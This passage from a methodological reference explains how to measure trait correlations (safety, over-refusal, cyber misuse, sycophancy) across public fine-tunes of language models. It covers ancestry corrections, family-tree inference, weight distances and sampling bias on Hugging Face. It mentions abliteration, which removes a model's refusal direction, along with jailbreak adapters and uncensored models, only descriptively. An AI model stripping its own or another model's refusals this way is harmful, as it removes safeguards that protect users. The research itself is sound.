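Their published table gives each model's loss, which is the instruct model's score minus the derivative's, so a positive number means the derivative did worse. A loss on safety means complying with more harmful requests, and a loss on over-refusal means refusing more harmless ones. (The table in the previous section reverses both signs, which doesn't change the correlations.) The figures below were calculated for this reference from those losses.

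| Models | Number | Correlation between safety and over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | −0.96 |
| Both families pooled | 12 | −0.49 |
| Both, after subtracting each family's average | 12 | −0.50 |

Safety and willingness to answer harmless requests show no relationship in the Llama models and an almost perfect one in the Qwen models. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that public fine-tunes show a moderate trade-off between the two, which is true of neither family.

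The numerator of the pooled correlation, the sum of products of deviations, is −667. About half of it (−338) comes from the gap between the two family averages. The Llama models lost more safety on average, and the Qwen models lost far more on over-refusal. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so this half is not evidence that the two traits are related. Nearly all the rest (−331) comes from differences among the four Qwen models, and differences among the eight Llama models contribute +2.

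Subtracting each family's average removes the differences between family averages, but the correlation hardly changes because the spread in over-refusal shrinks as well. The result still combines a correlation of 0.01 in Llama with one of −0.96 in Qwen. A single within-family figure is useful only if the traits are related in roughly the same way in each family, and these samples are too small to show whether they are. The 95% interval runs from −0.70 to 0.71 for Llama and from about −1.00 to 0.01 for Qwen, so even a correlation of −0.96 in four models is barely compatible with no correlation.

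### Change from parent, and what a wrong parent does

The simplest way to correct for ancestry is to measure each model's change from its immediate parent. Comparing every Granite derivative with IBM's original model, for example, would count the changes in Granite's two influential fine-tunes again in each of their descendants.

Errors in the parent's score also carry over into every difference calculated from it, so a parent is worth testing several times. If a lucky test run puts the parent three points too high on safety, all its children will appear to have lost three points more than they did.

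A wrongly chosen parent is a more serious problem, because

recorded change = true change + (true parent's score − assumed parent's score)

and the term in brackets is the same for every model with the same mistake. The Llama panel shows how large it can be. Meta's base model scores 17.5 points below the instruct model on safety and 34.5 below on cyber misuse. Imagine eight fine-tunes that changed nothing at all, five made from the instruct model and three from the base model, and suppose that a researcher compares all eight with the instruct model. Five would have recorded changes of 0 and 0, and three would have −17.5 and −34.5. The correlation between safety and cyber misuse would be exactly 1.

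If over-refusal replaced cyber misuse, the correlation would be exactly −1, because the base model does 3.5 points better than the instruct model on harmless requests. Neither correlation would come from fine-tuning. Real changes add to this pattern, which is why the strong correlation between safety and cyber misuse in the Llama panel weakened so much without the models that had the wrong parent.

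If every model in a tree were assigned the same wrong parent, the correlation within that tree would not change, because subtracting a constant from all the scores doesn't affect it. But the average changes would be wrong, and so would any comparison with other trees.

A correlation from a small sample is still unreliable when each fine-tune is compared with its actual parent. For the seven Llama fine-tunes, making this correction raises the correlation between losses on safety and over-refusal from 0.01 to 0.38, but leaving out one of them, code-instruct, lowers it to −0.22.

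### Separating trees from their members

With enough models, a researcher can calculate the correlation inside each tree and check whether it is similar across trees. Small trees give very noisy estimates, so many statisticians prefer multilevel regression. This method treats a model's score as the sum of an overall average, an offset shared by its tree, and a remainder specific to that model. It estimates all the offsets together and pulls those of small trees towards the average, whereas a separate analysis of each tree would leave them unadjusted.

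In *CogBench* (2024), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues were early to adjust for shared ancestry among language models. They ran seven experiments from cognitive psychology on 35 models and grouped fine-tuned versions with the model they came from. After this adjustment, models with more parameters still performed better, but training on code made no substantial difference.

Llama 2 70B and its chat version, two models from the same family in their data, scored the same on a task that involves inflating a balloon for money before it bursts, but they had opposite attitudes to risk. Models in this experiment tended either never to take a risk or always to risk everything. The developer's chat training evidently changed the model's attitude to risk without changing its score. Most of the 35 models were developers' own releases, so this is not evidence about what public fine-tuners do.

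Linguists have taken the approach further, because languages also come in families. Languages with more speakers tend to have a larger number of distinct sounds. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, tested this link in 1,182 languages with a multilevel model that estimates one correlation between the family offsets and another between individual languages' deviations from their families.

| Jäger's analysis | Correlation | 95% interval |
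|---|---|---|
| All languages treated as independent | 0.39 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Between families | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| Within families | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Within families, using a full family tree | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

The correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds exists only between language families. When a language gains speakers relative to others in its family, it does not gain sounds. Jäger concludes that population size does not directly affect the number of sounds and that a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident, influences both.

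Some correlations remain after correcting for ancestry. Jäger also examined whether languages that rely on prefixes tend to have prepositions (words such as "in" before the noun) rather than postpositions, which come after it. Treating 422 languages as independent gave a correlation of 0.79. With the full tree, the correlation between changes within families was weaker, at 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. In a simpler model that only grouped languages by family, the correlation could not be distinguished from zero.

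For public derivatives, the between-tree correlation mostly reflects the choices of companies such as Meta and Alibaba, and the within-tree correlation reflects what happens when people retrain those companies' models. The within-tree correlation is more relevant to whether traits change together. The between-tree correlation is also estimated from very few cases, because its sample size is the number of trees. Cameron and Miller warn that standard corrections for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are few groups, and "few" can mean anything below 20 to 50.

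### Independent contrasts

Grouping models by tree ignores the structure inside the tree, because two models made from the same fine-tune share more history than two that share only a base model. Felsenstein's solution was to compare the differences between relatives instead of their scores. These differences are called independent contrasts. Any difference between two siblings must have arisen after they separated, so it cannot depend on changes elsewhere in the tree.

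Take an invented tree in which a base model has two fine-tunes, E and F, both since deleted from the hub. E was the parent of models A and B, and F was the parent of C and D. The four surviving models have these scores:

| Model | Parent | Refusal rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 80 | 60 |
| B | E | 72 | 64 |
| C | F | 60 | 40 |
| D | F | 52 | 44 |

The ordinary correlation between refusal and mathematics is 0.84. Felsenstein's method also needs branch lengths, which measure the change expected along each step. For models, the amount of training might serve as branch length. Suppose the steps from the base model to E and F each have length 7, and the four later steps each have length 2.

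1. Subtract B from A, which gives 8 for refusal and −4 for mathematics. Under random drift, the variance of such a difference is proportional to the total length of the two branches, 2 + 2 = 4. Dividing by its square root, 2, gives 4 and −2.
2. Do the same for C and D. The result is again 4 and −2.
3. Estimate E as the average of A and B (76 and 62), and F as the average of C and D (56 and 42). If the branches had different lengths, the shorter one would get more weight.
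4. Lengthen the branches to E and F, because these are estimates and not measurements. The extra length is (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1, which makes each branch 8.
5. Subtract F from E, which gives 20 and 20. Divide by √(8 + 8) = 4 to get 5 and 5.

Four models have produced three contrasts. Their correlation is calculated around zero, since it is arbitrary whether one subtracts B from A or A from B:

r = (4 × −2 + 4 × −2 + 5 × 5) / √[(16 + 16 + 25) × (4 + 4 + 25)] = 9 / √(57 × 33) = 0.21

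The correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.21. Most of the original figure came from one old difference between E and F, which the ordinary calculation counted as if it had arisen independently in all four models. In both sibling pairs, the model that refused more was worse at mathematics.

Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, compare contrasts with the older practice of choosing one language per family. Such balanced samples discard most of the data and are still never fully independent. On the hub, choosing one fine-tune per base model would reduce a thousand fine-tunes of ten base models to ten. Contrasts keep all the models and adjust the statistics for shared ancestry.

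### Do these methods suit language models?

A large advantage of model trees over biological ones is that the ancestors often still exist. If E, F and the base model were available in the example, a researcher could test them and calculate six parent-to-child changes, one for each branch, instead of estimating two missing ancestors to get three contrasts.

The assumption of random drift is harder to defend. Felsenstein's method treats a trait as equally likely to rise or fall at each step. If every child of a model instead shifts by a common amount d, plus random variation with variance v, the expected squared difference is d² + v between parent and child and 2v between two siblings. Without a common shift, siblings should resemble each other less than they resemble their parent, but if d² is greater than v, they will resemble each other more.

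Laufer and colleagues found that siblings across Hugging Face closely resemble each other, which fits the second pattern, though only for metadata and not for behaviour. Some of the resemblance may come from software, as about 30% of derivatives have model cards that contain a phrase like "automatically generated". Licences also changed mostly from restrictive towards permissive.

Han and Takahashi's data allow a rough test on behaviour. The table, again calculated for this reference, treats the five Llama models that descend from the instruct model as one group of siblings and the four Qwen models as another. It gives the typical difference (the root mean square) for each group in percentage points.

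| Axis | Llama, between siblings | Llama, child and parent | Qwen, between siblings | Qwen, child and parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6.1 | 4.0 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| Cyber misuse | 11.9 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Over-refusal | 7.4 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| General ability | 5.6 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 11.2 |

If fine-tunes drifted at random, two siblings would differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as each differs from their parent. Safety and cyber misuse are consistent with this in both families. Over-refusal in Qwen is not, and neither is general ability, which got worse in nearly every fine-tune. With nine models this is only suggestive, but some behaviours seem to drift at random while others move in a common direction.

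A shift shared by a whole family of models can reverse the sign of a correlation if the researcher handles it carelessly. All four Qwen models got worse on both over-refusal and general ability. Correlating their changes around zero, as one would with contrasts, gives 0.62. Correlating them around the family's average change gives −0.78, because the models that worsened more on one measure tended to worsen less on the other. Contrasts between siblings avoid this problem because the shared shift cancels out, but it doesn't cancel between models that are different numbers of generations from their shared ancestor.

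Jäger's tree model replaces pure drift with a process in which a trait wanders at random but is also pulled towards a long-run level μ. If the trait starts at x₀, its expected value after time t is

μ + (x₀ − μ)e^(−λt)

where λ is the strength of the pull. This may suit fine-tuning better, since toxicity seemed to move towards a common level when Hawkins and colleagues trained six instruct models on the same data. Uploaders use different data, however, so there is no reason to expect one level for the whole hub.

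If the training data pulls a fine-tune's score strongly enough, the parent's score stops mattering. Felsenstein allowed for the equivalent in biology, where a trait that adapts almost instantly to its surroundings carries no trace of ancestry and needs no correction for it. Two such traits may still correlate because the same surroundings, or the same training data in the case of fine-tunes, shaped both.

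Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend checking how strongly a trait follows the tree before correcting for ancestry. One test shuffles the scores at random among the tips of the tree many times. If relatives' real scores are more alike than their scores in at least 95% of the shuffles, ancestry has detectably affected the trait. A researcher could run this test separately for refusal, toxicity and mathematics, since the results may well differ. Some measures of this kind are unreliable with fewer than 20 tips, so the existing audits are too small for them.

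A family tree cannot account for similarities that arise between separate families. Uploaders use the same datasets on models from different companies, much as neighbouring languages borrow from each other. A correction for ancestry would therefore count the similar shifts in over-refusal in the Qwen and Llama models trained on the same harmful dialogues as two independent events.

### Inferring a missing tree

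All these methods require knowing which model came from which, and labels on the hub can be missing or wrong. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) showed in *PhyloLM* that a family tree of models can be inferred from the text they write. They had each model continue truncated lines from mathematics and programming test sets. About 128 such prompts, with 32 continuations each, gave a good balance between computation and precision. The method compares only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into different units.

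If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of prompt g that begin with the characters a, and P₂(a|g) is the same for the second model, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) · P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²]

with each sum over all prompts and continuations. This is a cosine, equal to 1 when the two models continue every prompt in the same proportions and 0 when they never overlap. The distance between them is −log S, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns a table of distances into a tree.

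Yax and colleagues tested this on models from the Mistral family whose makers had documented their origins. They used the outputs of five models at the tips to reconstruct the family tree, and with mathematics prompts the result matched the true tree exactly. When they used programming prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped families correctly.

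The tree is less helpful for finding a model's parent. The algorithm comes from biology, where ancestors are extinct, so it places every model at a tip, even the parents of other models. Mistral 7B, for example, appears beside its own fine-tunes rather than above them. A researcher could use such a tree to estimate how closely models are related, but would need other evidence, such as the weights, to calculate how each model differs from its parent.

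Models trained on similar data can also look as if they share an ancestor. The inferred tree partly mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, and Yax and colleagues point out that some of these models were trained on versions of the same web archive. This makes the tree a less accurate record of ancestry, but it may make the tree more useful for correcting for non-independence, since shared data also makes models alike.

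The distances also predicted ability, as a formula fitted to the other families predicted a left-out family's scores on six benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.68. Models that write alike tend to have similar skills, which is a reason to expect substantial similarity within a tree in any study of ability. Yax and colleagues took their prompts from datasets other than the six benchmarks. A study of refusal would need the same separation, because a tree built from refusals would group models that refuse alike, and using it to correct for ancestry would also correct for the pattern being studied.

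## What can be concluded when the training data are unknown?

A correct family tree identifies the model each fine-tune started from, but not its training data, which most uploaders do not name. When two traits shift together in a fine-tune whose data are unknown, a researcher cannot tell whether the traits are linked inside the model or the fine-tune was trained directly on both.

### What uploaders write down

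Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of the 1.86 million models in their census. Derivatives have cards more often than this, since nearly every model in a family tree has one, but a card may be only a few characters long. On average, a child model's card is about half the length of its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain the words "automatically generated". All of these cards belong to fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software adds the wording.

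Uploaders can name their training data in a machine-readable label. In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) found these labels on about 14% of 159,132 models in February 2023. Some uploaders describe their data only in the text of the model card, so counting labels underestimates how many disclose it. The researchers also read the cards of 389 heavily downloaded models and found that 226 gave some information about data, but only 143 of those 226 also had the label.

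*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of models with a dataset label had halved to 7.1% by August 2025. The number of labelled models still rose from about 23,000 to about 136,000, because the hub had grown twelvefold to 1.92 million models. Nardone, Canfora and Di Penta (2026), in *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use*, followed the hub for more than a year and also found that disclosure of training data remained limited. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers a smaller set of about 98,000 models and reports a dataset entry for 39% and training settings for 25%.

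A label can also be uninformative. The most common dataset label in Laufer and colleagues' census is "imagefolder", a generic software term for a folder of pictures. Jewitt and colleagues could not match 2,321 of 12,514 dataset names to a dataset on the hub. They also counted a model as linked to a dataset if any of its ancestors named one, which is reasonable for tracing licences but too broad for studying what fine-tuning changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* applied a stricter annotation rule that considered only the data used to make the derivative itself. Under that rule, a fine-tune of a model with public training data still counts as undisclosed if its maker mentions no additional data.

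In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The true rates may be lower, because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer.

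About 64% of publishers said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting their work fully, while 13% said the same of proprietary data. Some uploaders might therefore identify their training data if a researcher asked.

### Bundled data or entanglement?

Suppose an uploader trains an instruct model on 10,000 role-play dialogues in which the character never refuses anything and constantly flatters the user. After training, the share of harmful requests the model refuses falls from 80% to 50%, and its sycophancy, measured as the share of users' mistaken opinions it agrees with, rises from 20% to 45%.

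If a fine-tuned model refuses less and is more sycophantic, the cause could be training data that contained both compliant answers, which lowered refusal, and flattery, which raised sycophancy. If the two traits were entangled, training on the compliant answers would raise sycophancy even without any flattery in the data.

Suppose twenty uploaders use role-play data like this, and twenty others use programming exercises that affect neither trait. Across the forty models, the correlation between changes in refusal and sycophancy would be exactly −1. Testing another thousand models of the same two kinds would give the same result.

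A simple model shows what the correlation measures. Let R be how strongly a dataset teaches the model not to refuse, and F how strongly it teaches flattery. Then

change in refusal = −(aR + cF)

change in sycophancy = bF + dR

Here a and b are the direct effects of the data, and c and d are the effects of entanglement. There are two entanglement terms because a link may work in only one direction. If c and d are both zero, and a and b are positive, the correlation between the two changes is the correlation between R and F with its sign reversed, so it depends only on how often uploaders choose data that contain both ingredients.

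The table below gives invented results for two cases. In the first, the traits are not linked. In the second, learning not to refuse adds 15 points of sycophancy, and flattery in the data adds only 10.

| Training data | Refusal, both cases | Sycophancy, no link | Sycophancy, with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals, much flattery | −30 | +25 | +25 |
| No refusals, no flattery | −30 | 0 | +15 |
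| Normal refusals, much flattery | 0 | +25 | +10 |

The role-play data in the first row give the same result in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs fine-tunes like those in the second row, whose documented data teach only one of the traits. If sycophancy rises anyway, the data did not teach it directly. Testing for a link in the other direction, from flattery to refusal, would require data like those in the third row.

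The hub may already contain suitable fine-tunes. Where the datasets are public, a researcher can count the refusals and flattering answers in each one, then use regression across many models to estimate a, b, c and d. This works only if the two counts vary separately. If every dataset without refusals were also full of flattery, regression could not separate their effects, however many fine-tunes were included.

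Data that teach only one thing are hard to find, partly because models also learn from what a dataset leaves out. Programming exercises, for instance, rarely contain refusals. The model code-instruct was trained on CodeAlpaca-20k, a documented set of such exercises. If they made the model safer by teaching it to follow instructions, then instruction-following would be a third trait that connects programming with safety.

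Training models from different companies on the same data, as one uploader did with harmful dialogues, is a weaker test. Both models could shift in the same way because they share the same internal link between traits, especially if their developers trained them in similar ways.

Some derivatives don't have this problem because their makers used no training examples. For example, an uploader can abliterate a model by removing its refusal direction from the weights. Han and Takahashi list this method, and no training dataset, for the abliterated 1B Llama. If such a model became more sycophantic, bundled data could not be the reason, though the edit might have caused unrelated damage.

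The researcher would first have to check that the edit worked. The abliterated Llama lost very little safety in the audit, so the stability of its other scores is not evidence against a link between them and safety. Hawkins and colleagues did not measure how much abliteration reduced Gemma 2's refusals, so the model's nearly unchanged toxicity is hard to interpret. The name "abliterated" also doesn't guarantee that a model was edited without training, since the maker of the abliterated 27B Qwen published an adapter, which may have involved training.

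If uncensored role-play models are usually sycophantic, a person choosing one can expect sycophancy without knowing its cause, provided that uploaders keep using similar data, but a developer who plans to reduce refusals with different data needs to know the cause.

### When the data have a name

A dataset's name may not indicate everything a model learned from it. The model card for Qwen3-1.7B-FC lists three datasets for training models to use software tools, but it also mentions refusal penalties, so the training rewards covered refusal as well as tool use. The sharp rise in this model's refusals is therefore poor evidence that learning to use tools changes refusal by itself.

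Training datasets can include text written by other language models. Sushi-Coder, a programming fine-tune in the same panel, used a dataset with "claude-4.5-opus" in its name, which suggests that Anthropic's Claude wrote at least some of the answers. A model trained on them could pick up Claude's way of declining requests along with its programming style, even if the uploader wanted only the programming.

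Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, traced by hand the models and data behind 15 families of large models. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the final model. They call this dependence "AI entanglement", which is different from a link between traits inside one model. In one case, an early version of Claude 4 learned false statements from text that Claude 3 had generated, and repeated them. A researcher who knew that a dataset contained model-generated text, but not which model wrote it, could easily miss the source of a behaviour.

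### Recovering a missing parent from the weights

Only 29.6% of the models in Jewitt and colleagues' count name a base model. People who check a base model mostly rely on these same labels. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers and 40% of users verified a base model from the hub's metadata, while 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspected the weights or did another manual audit.

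Weights can help identify a parent because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Han and Takahashi measured the relative change in one block of parameters, W:

δ = ‖W_derivative − W_instruct‖ / ‖W_instruct‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. If the instruct model's block contained two parameters, 3 and 4, its size would be √(9 + 16) = 5. A derivative model with 3.1 and 4 would differ by 0.1, so δ would be 0.1/5, or 2%.

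A researcher can look for a model's parent by calculating this distance from every plausible candidate and seeing which is closest. The weights gave only indirect support for tracing Aegis and code-instruct to Meta's base model. Those two models and the base model are all equally far from the instruct version, but that doesn't show they are close to each other. Measuring each model's distance from the base model would be a better test.

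No single cut-off works for every derivative. A programming model made by pruning and retraining the 27B Qwen differs from the instruct version by 9.3%, because its maker altered the network heavily. The 27B jailbreak adapter shows no difference at layer 28, where Han and Takahashi measured, because it changes only layers 48 to 63. A search for parents should therefore cover the whole network.

How close two models are does not show which came first. The overall size of the weights is one clue. Laufer and colleagues cite a finding by Sclocchi and colleagues that models with larger weights tend to be higher in the family tree. Upload dates are another clue, though the hub began recording them only on 2 March 2022 and gives that date to everything older. If the true parent is no longer on the hub, the closest model still there may be a sibling.

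Laufer and colleagues also describe an earlier "atlas" by Horwitz and colleagues, which covers 1.1 million models and maps the relationships within certain families. If a model's parent is recorded wrongly, researchers can use such maps to find the right one and correct the measured change on every trait, but they cannot use them to recover the training data.

Even an exact comparison of a fine-tune's weights with its parent's gives little evidence of how the training data changed its behavior. Of all the fine-tunes in its panel, Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the smallest weight change in the measured block, 0.1%, but the largest change in refusal scores. Han and Takahashi also tested whether the weight changes in the small models aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was about 0.022, roughly what a random direction would give, so a researcher could not have used it to tell which fine-tunes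 had learned to refuse more.

### The cost of using only documented models

Studying only models with good records would avoid missing data but leave few models to study, as Han and Takahashi's search shows. In January 2026 they collected fine-tunes and adapters of four popular models with one to two billion parameters. They kept those whose model cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model judge what each card documented.

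| Stage | Models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and adapters found | 2,688 |
| Card contains the chosen keywords | 1,298 |
| Card states the training method | 1,060 |
| Card names the training dataset | 362 |
| Card discusses safety | 147 |
| Card covers task, method, dataset and safety | 65 |
| Models in the final panels | 14 |
| Of these, made by third parties | 11 |

Among the cards that passed the keyword filter, 82% described the training method, but only 28% described the training data. Training software can fill in the method automatically, which may explain some of the difference. Only 65 cards, or 2.4% of the original collection, covered all four subjects.

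The final number is small partly because of documentation, but also because Han and Takahashi wanted a variety of tasks and methods and dropped two of the four families. Of the 11 models made by third parties, ten name a training dataset and six have a safety note. In the original collection, 13% of all models have a filtered card that names a dataset, and 5% have one that discusses safety.

People who document their models may also train them differently. For example, they may be more likely to work in organised teams and to remove offensive material from their data. If so, the documented models would vary less in refusal or toxicity than the rest of the hub, which would weaken the trait correlations measured among them.

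The size of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose the correlation between two traits is r across all fine-tunes, and the documented ones have only u times the normal spread on one trait. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and documentation depends only on that one trait, the correlation among documented models is

r_doc = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.25 / √0.8125 = 0.28. The relationship between the traits would be the same in both groups, but the correlation would be much weaker in the documented one. If documentation depended on both traits, the correlation could rise or fall.

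Small samples also make large chance correlations more likely. If two traits were unrelated, 95% of samples of 65 independent models would give a correlation between −0.24 and 0.24. With 11 models, the range would be −0.60 to 0.60. Shared ancestry among the models would widen both ranges.

Documented derivatives are easier to find for the smaller model than for the larger one. Han and Takahashi found 3,353 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, and 213 of their model cards covered all four subjects, which would be enough for a far larger audit than any so far. For the 27B Qwen, they found 132 derivatives and only four such cards. The published descriptions of the four 27B derivatives they tested don't list any training datasets, so readers can't use them to tell whether traits changed together because the training data bundled them or because the traits are entangled in the model.

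A study could include both documented fine-tunes, which would help to explain why traits shift together, and a random sample of undocumented ones, which would show whether the pattern holds more widely. If the correlation were much stronger in the random sample, the researcher would have reason to suspect that the documented models were unusually alike, or that the undocumented data combined the traits more often.

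## How do popularity, deletion and broken uploads bias the sample?

A fine-tune reaches a published study only if its maker uploads it and leaves it online, and a researcher notices it and can run it. When the reasons models drop out are related to the traits under study, two unrelated traits can correlate among the models that remain. A random sample of the hub would include undocumented fine-tunes, but it would still leave out models that their makers kept private or deleted.

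### Models that never become public

Nobody knows how many fine-tunes people train without publishing them. The nearest thing to a count covers models kept private on Hugging Face. When the hub reached a million public models, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it hosted nearly as many private ones, according to The Decoder. In an undated post reproduced on the website traeai, Delangue puts the private share of models and datasets at 50%.

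Companies built many of these private models for their own use, and the models may work as well as the public ones. Discarded training runs matter more for selection bias, and most of them are probably never uploaded. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores vary with the random seed, so someone who ran the same fine-tune five times and published a favourite could shift the trait's score by several points.

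### Deleted and replaced models

Evidence on deletion is limited. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) followed 52,227 language-model repositories (the folders that hold each model's files), and 95 of them (0.2%) became unreachable during the study.

A low average deletion rate can hide large losses in one part of the hub. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of models stripped of their refusals, found one account with 936 compressed copies of such models, 11% of all the copies it counted. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. It is unclear from the census whether the owner or the hub removed them. The models were copies of other people's, so many of the originals may still be available.

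Hubs also remove models because of what they do. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 image generators to Hugging Face after Civitai, another hub, banned them. A sample from either site would have misrepresented how common such models were. Moderation can also be inconsistent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the Chinese president but kept others that imitated Joe Biden in essentially the same way.

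Those were image and audio models. No published study seems to have compared the behaviour of deleted language models with that of models still online, so it is unknown whether, for example, the most compliant fine-tunes disappear sooner.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In the versioning study, weight files accounted for 41% of all recorded file changes, and the repositories that changed them did so 12 times on average. Fewer than 7% of model names included a version number. Two researchers who test the same upload six months apart may therefore be testing different weights. They can avoid this by recording the exact version they used, since the hub keeps a history of each repository's changes.

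### What popularity measures

Researchers who cannot test every model often start with the most downloaded ones. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) took the top 4,023 of 555,755 repositories by downloads and reported a 98% confidence level with a 2% margin of error. Those figures account only for the chance error in a random sample, so they don't measure how far the most downloaded models differ from the rest.

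A small share of models receives about half of the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* combined the 200 most downloaded models from each week between June 2020 and August 2025. The resulting 2,875 models, out of 1.88 million, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. More than a million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4%.

Some downloads don't reflect anyone's choice of model. One widely used program for running language models automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small and outdated model, whenever its developers test their code. To limit such effects, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user per model per day, and its main analysis includes only downloads from a model's first year. Even then, it treats downloads as a rough indicator of attention and reuse.

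*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what popular models have in common. It listed all 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026 and kept the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size. The study covers only the 66,909 of these that had two or more likes, so it doesn't describe the other 93%, which had one like or none.

Popular models had longer model cards, with a median of 451 words in the top 10% by downloads and 234 in the bottom 80%. They also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on 26 features of this kind, including file counts and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranks them correctly about 86% of the time when popularity is measured by downloads and about 85% when it is measured by likes.

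None of the features measured how well a model worked, so the study cannot show how much performance contributes to popularity. It also doesn't show that a longer card attracts users, since well-known developers may write longer cards. But a researcher who samples popular models will also select for good documentation, with the effects described in the previous section.

Which models count as popular also depends on the measure and the date. Downloads and likes had a rank correlation of only 0.36 in Wu and colleagues' data. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the thousand most downloaded models changed from one snapshot to the next. Two studies that select popular fine-tunes by the same rule, but on different dates, could therefore test largely different models.

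### Hidden gems

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested whether the most popular models are also the best. The study ran 2,026 models from the Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B trees. Models in the same tree cost about the same to run, so a user would have no financial reason to prefer a worse one.

Kahana and colleagues aimed to take 400 fully trained fine-tunes from each tree, the 300 most popular and 100 drawn at random, and up to 400 adapters chosen the same way. Each model answered 2,500 questions, split equally among science, general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, Python programming and school mathematics. The researchers tested every model with and without its own system prompt and kept the better score on each subject.

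They called a model a hidden gem if it was outside the top 1% of its tree by downloads, in the top 1% by score, and better than every model in the top 1% by downloads. They found one in every tree for every subject and for the overall score.

The table gives percentages of correct answers. The "average model" column is the expected score of a model picked at random from those tested.

| Model tree | Models tested | Overall: average model | Overall: best official model | Overall: best gem | Official model's rank | Mathematics: official model and best gem |
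|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | about 57 | 83.5 and 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 30 | 89.7 and 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 62 | 40.6 and 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 41 | 83.2 and 96.0 |

Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the same questions were used to pick the gems and to score them. Each subject had 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points at 83% accuracy. If 600 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about five points too high. Models in one tree probably fail on many of the same questions, which would make the effect smaller. The gains of 13 and 40 points in mathematics are too large to be luck.

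The Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics came from the chip company Nvidia, so a rarely downloaded fine-tune isn't necessarily amateur work. It was also one of the few gems that a user could have found by reading model cards. Nineteen of the 24 gems had no performance figures on their cards, and three had figures only for South-East Asian languages, which were irrelevant to the subjects where these models excelled.

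Kahana and colleagues also state that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads. That would be about 30 of the hub's two million models. This is hard to reconcile with the download logs, where 2,875 models accounted for only about half of downloads. Concentration within a single tree is easier to believe. In the Qwen 3B tree, the official base and instruct models had over 80% of the downloads.

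### Why popular models miss both ends

The gems are exceptions, since between 78% and 95% of the tested models in each tree scored below the best official one, and a random pick scored 11 to 18 points lower. The average for a whole tree may be even lower, because Kahana and colleagues chose most of the tested models for their popularity.

They describe the vast majority of uploads as "low-quality or broken", but don't report how many were broken and how many were only low-quality. Some models may have scored poorly because the test cut off answers to mathematics and programming questions after 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fine-tune trained to reason at length could therefore fail before reaching its answer.

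A sample of the most popular models would consist largely of official releases and other well-known versions, which score above most models in the tree but below the best. It would leave out nearly all the poor and broken models, as well as the little-known models that score highest. This narrower range of ability would usually weaken the correlations between ability and other traits, as it does among documented models.

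The study measured only skills, so it provides no evidence on whether popular fine-tunes are unusual in their refusals or toxicity. They may well be, since uncensored models appear on the hub's trending list.

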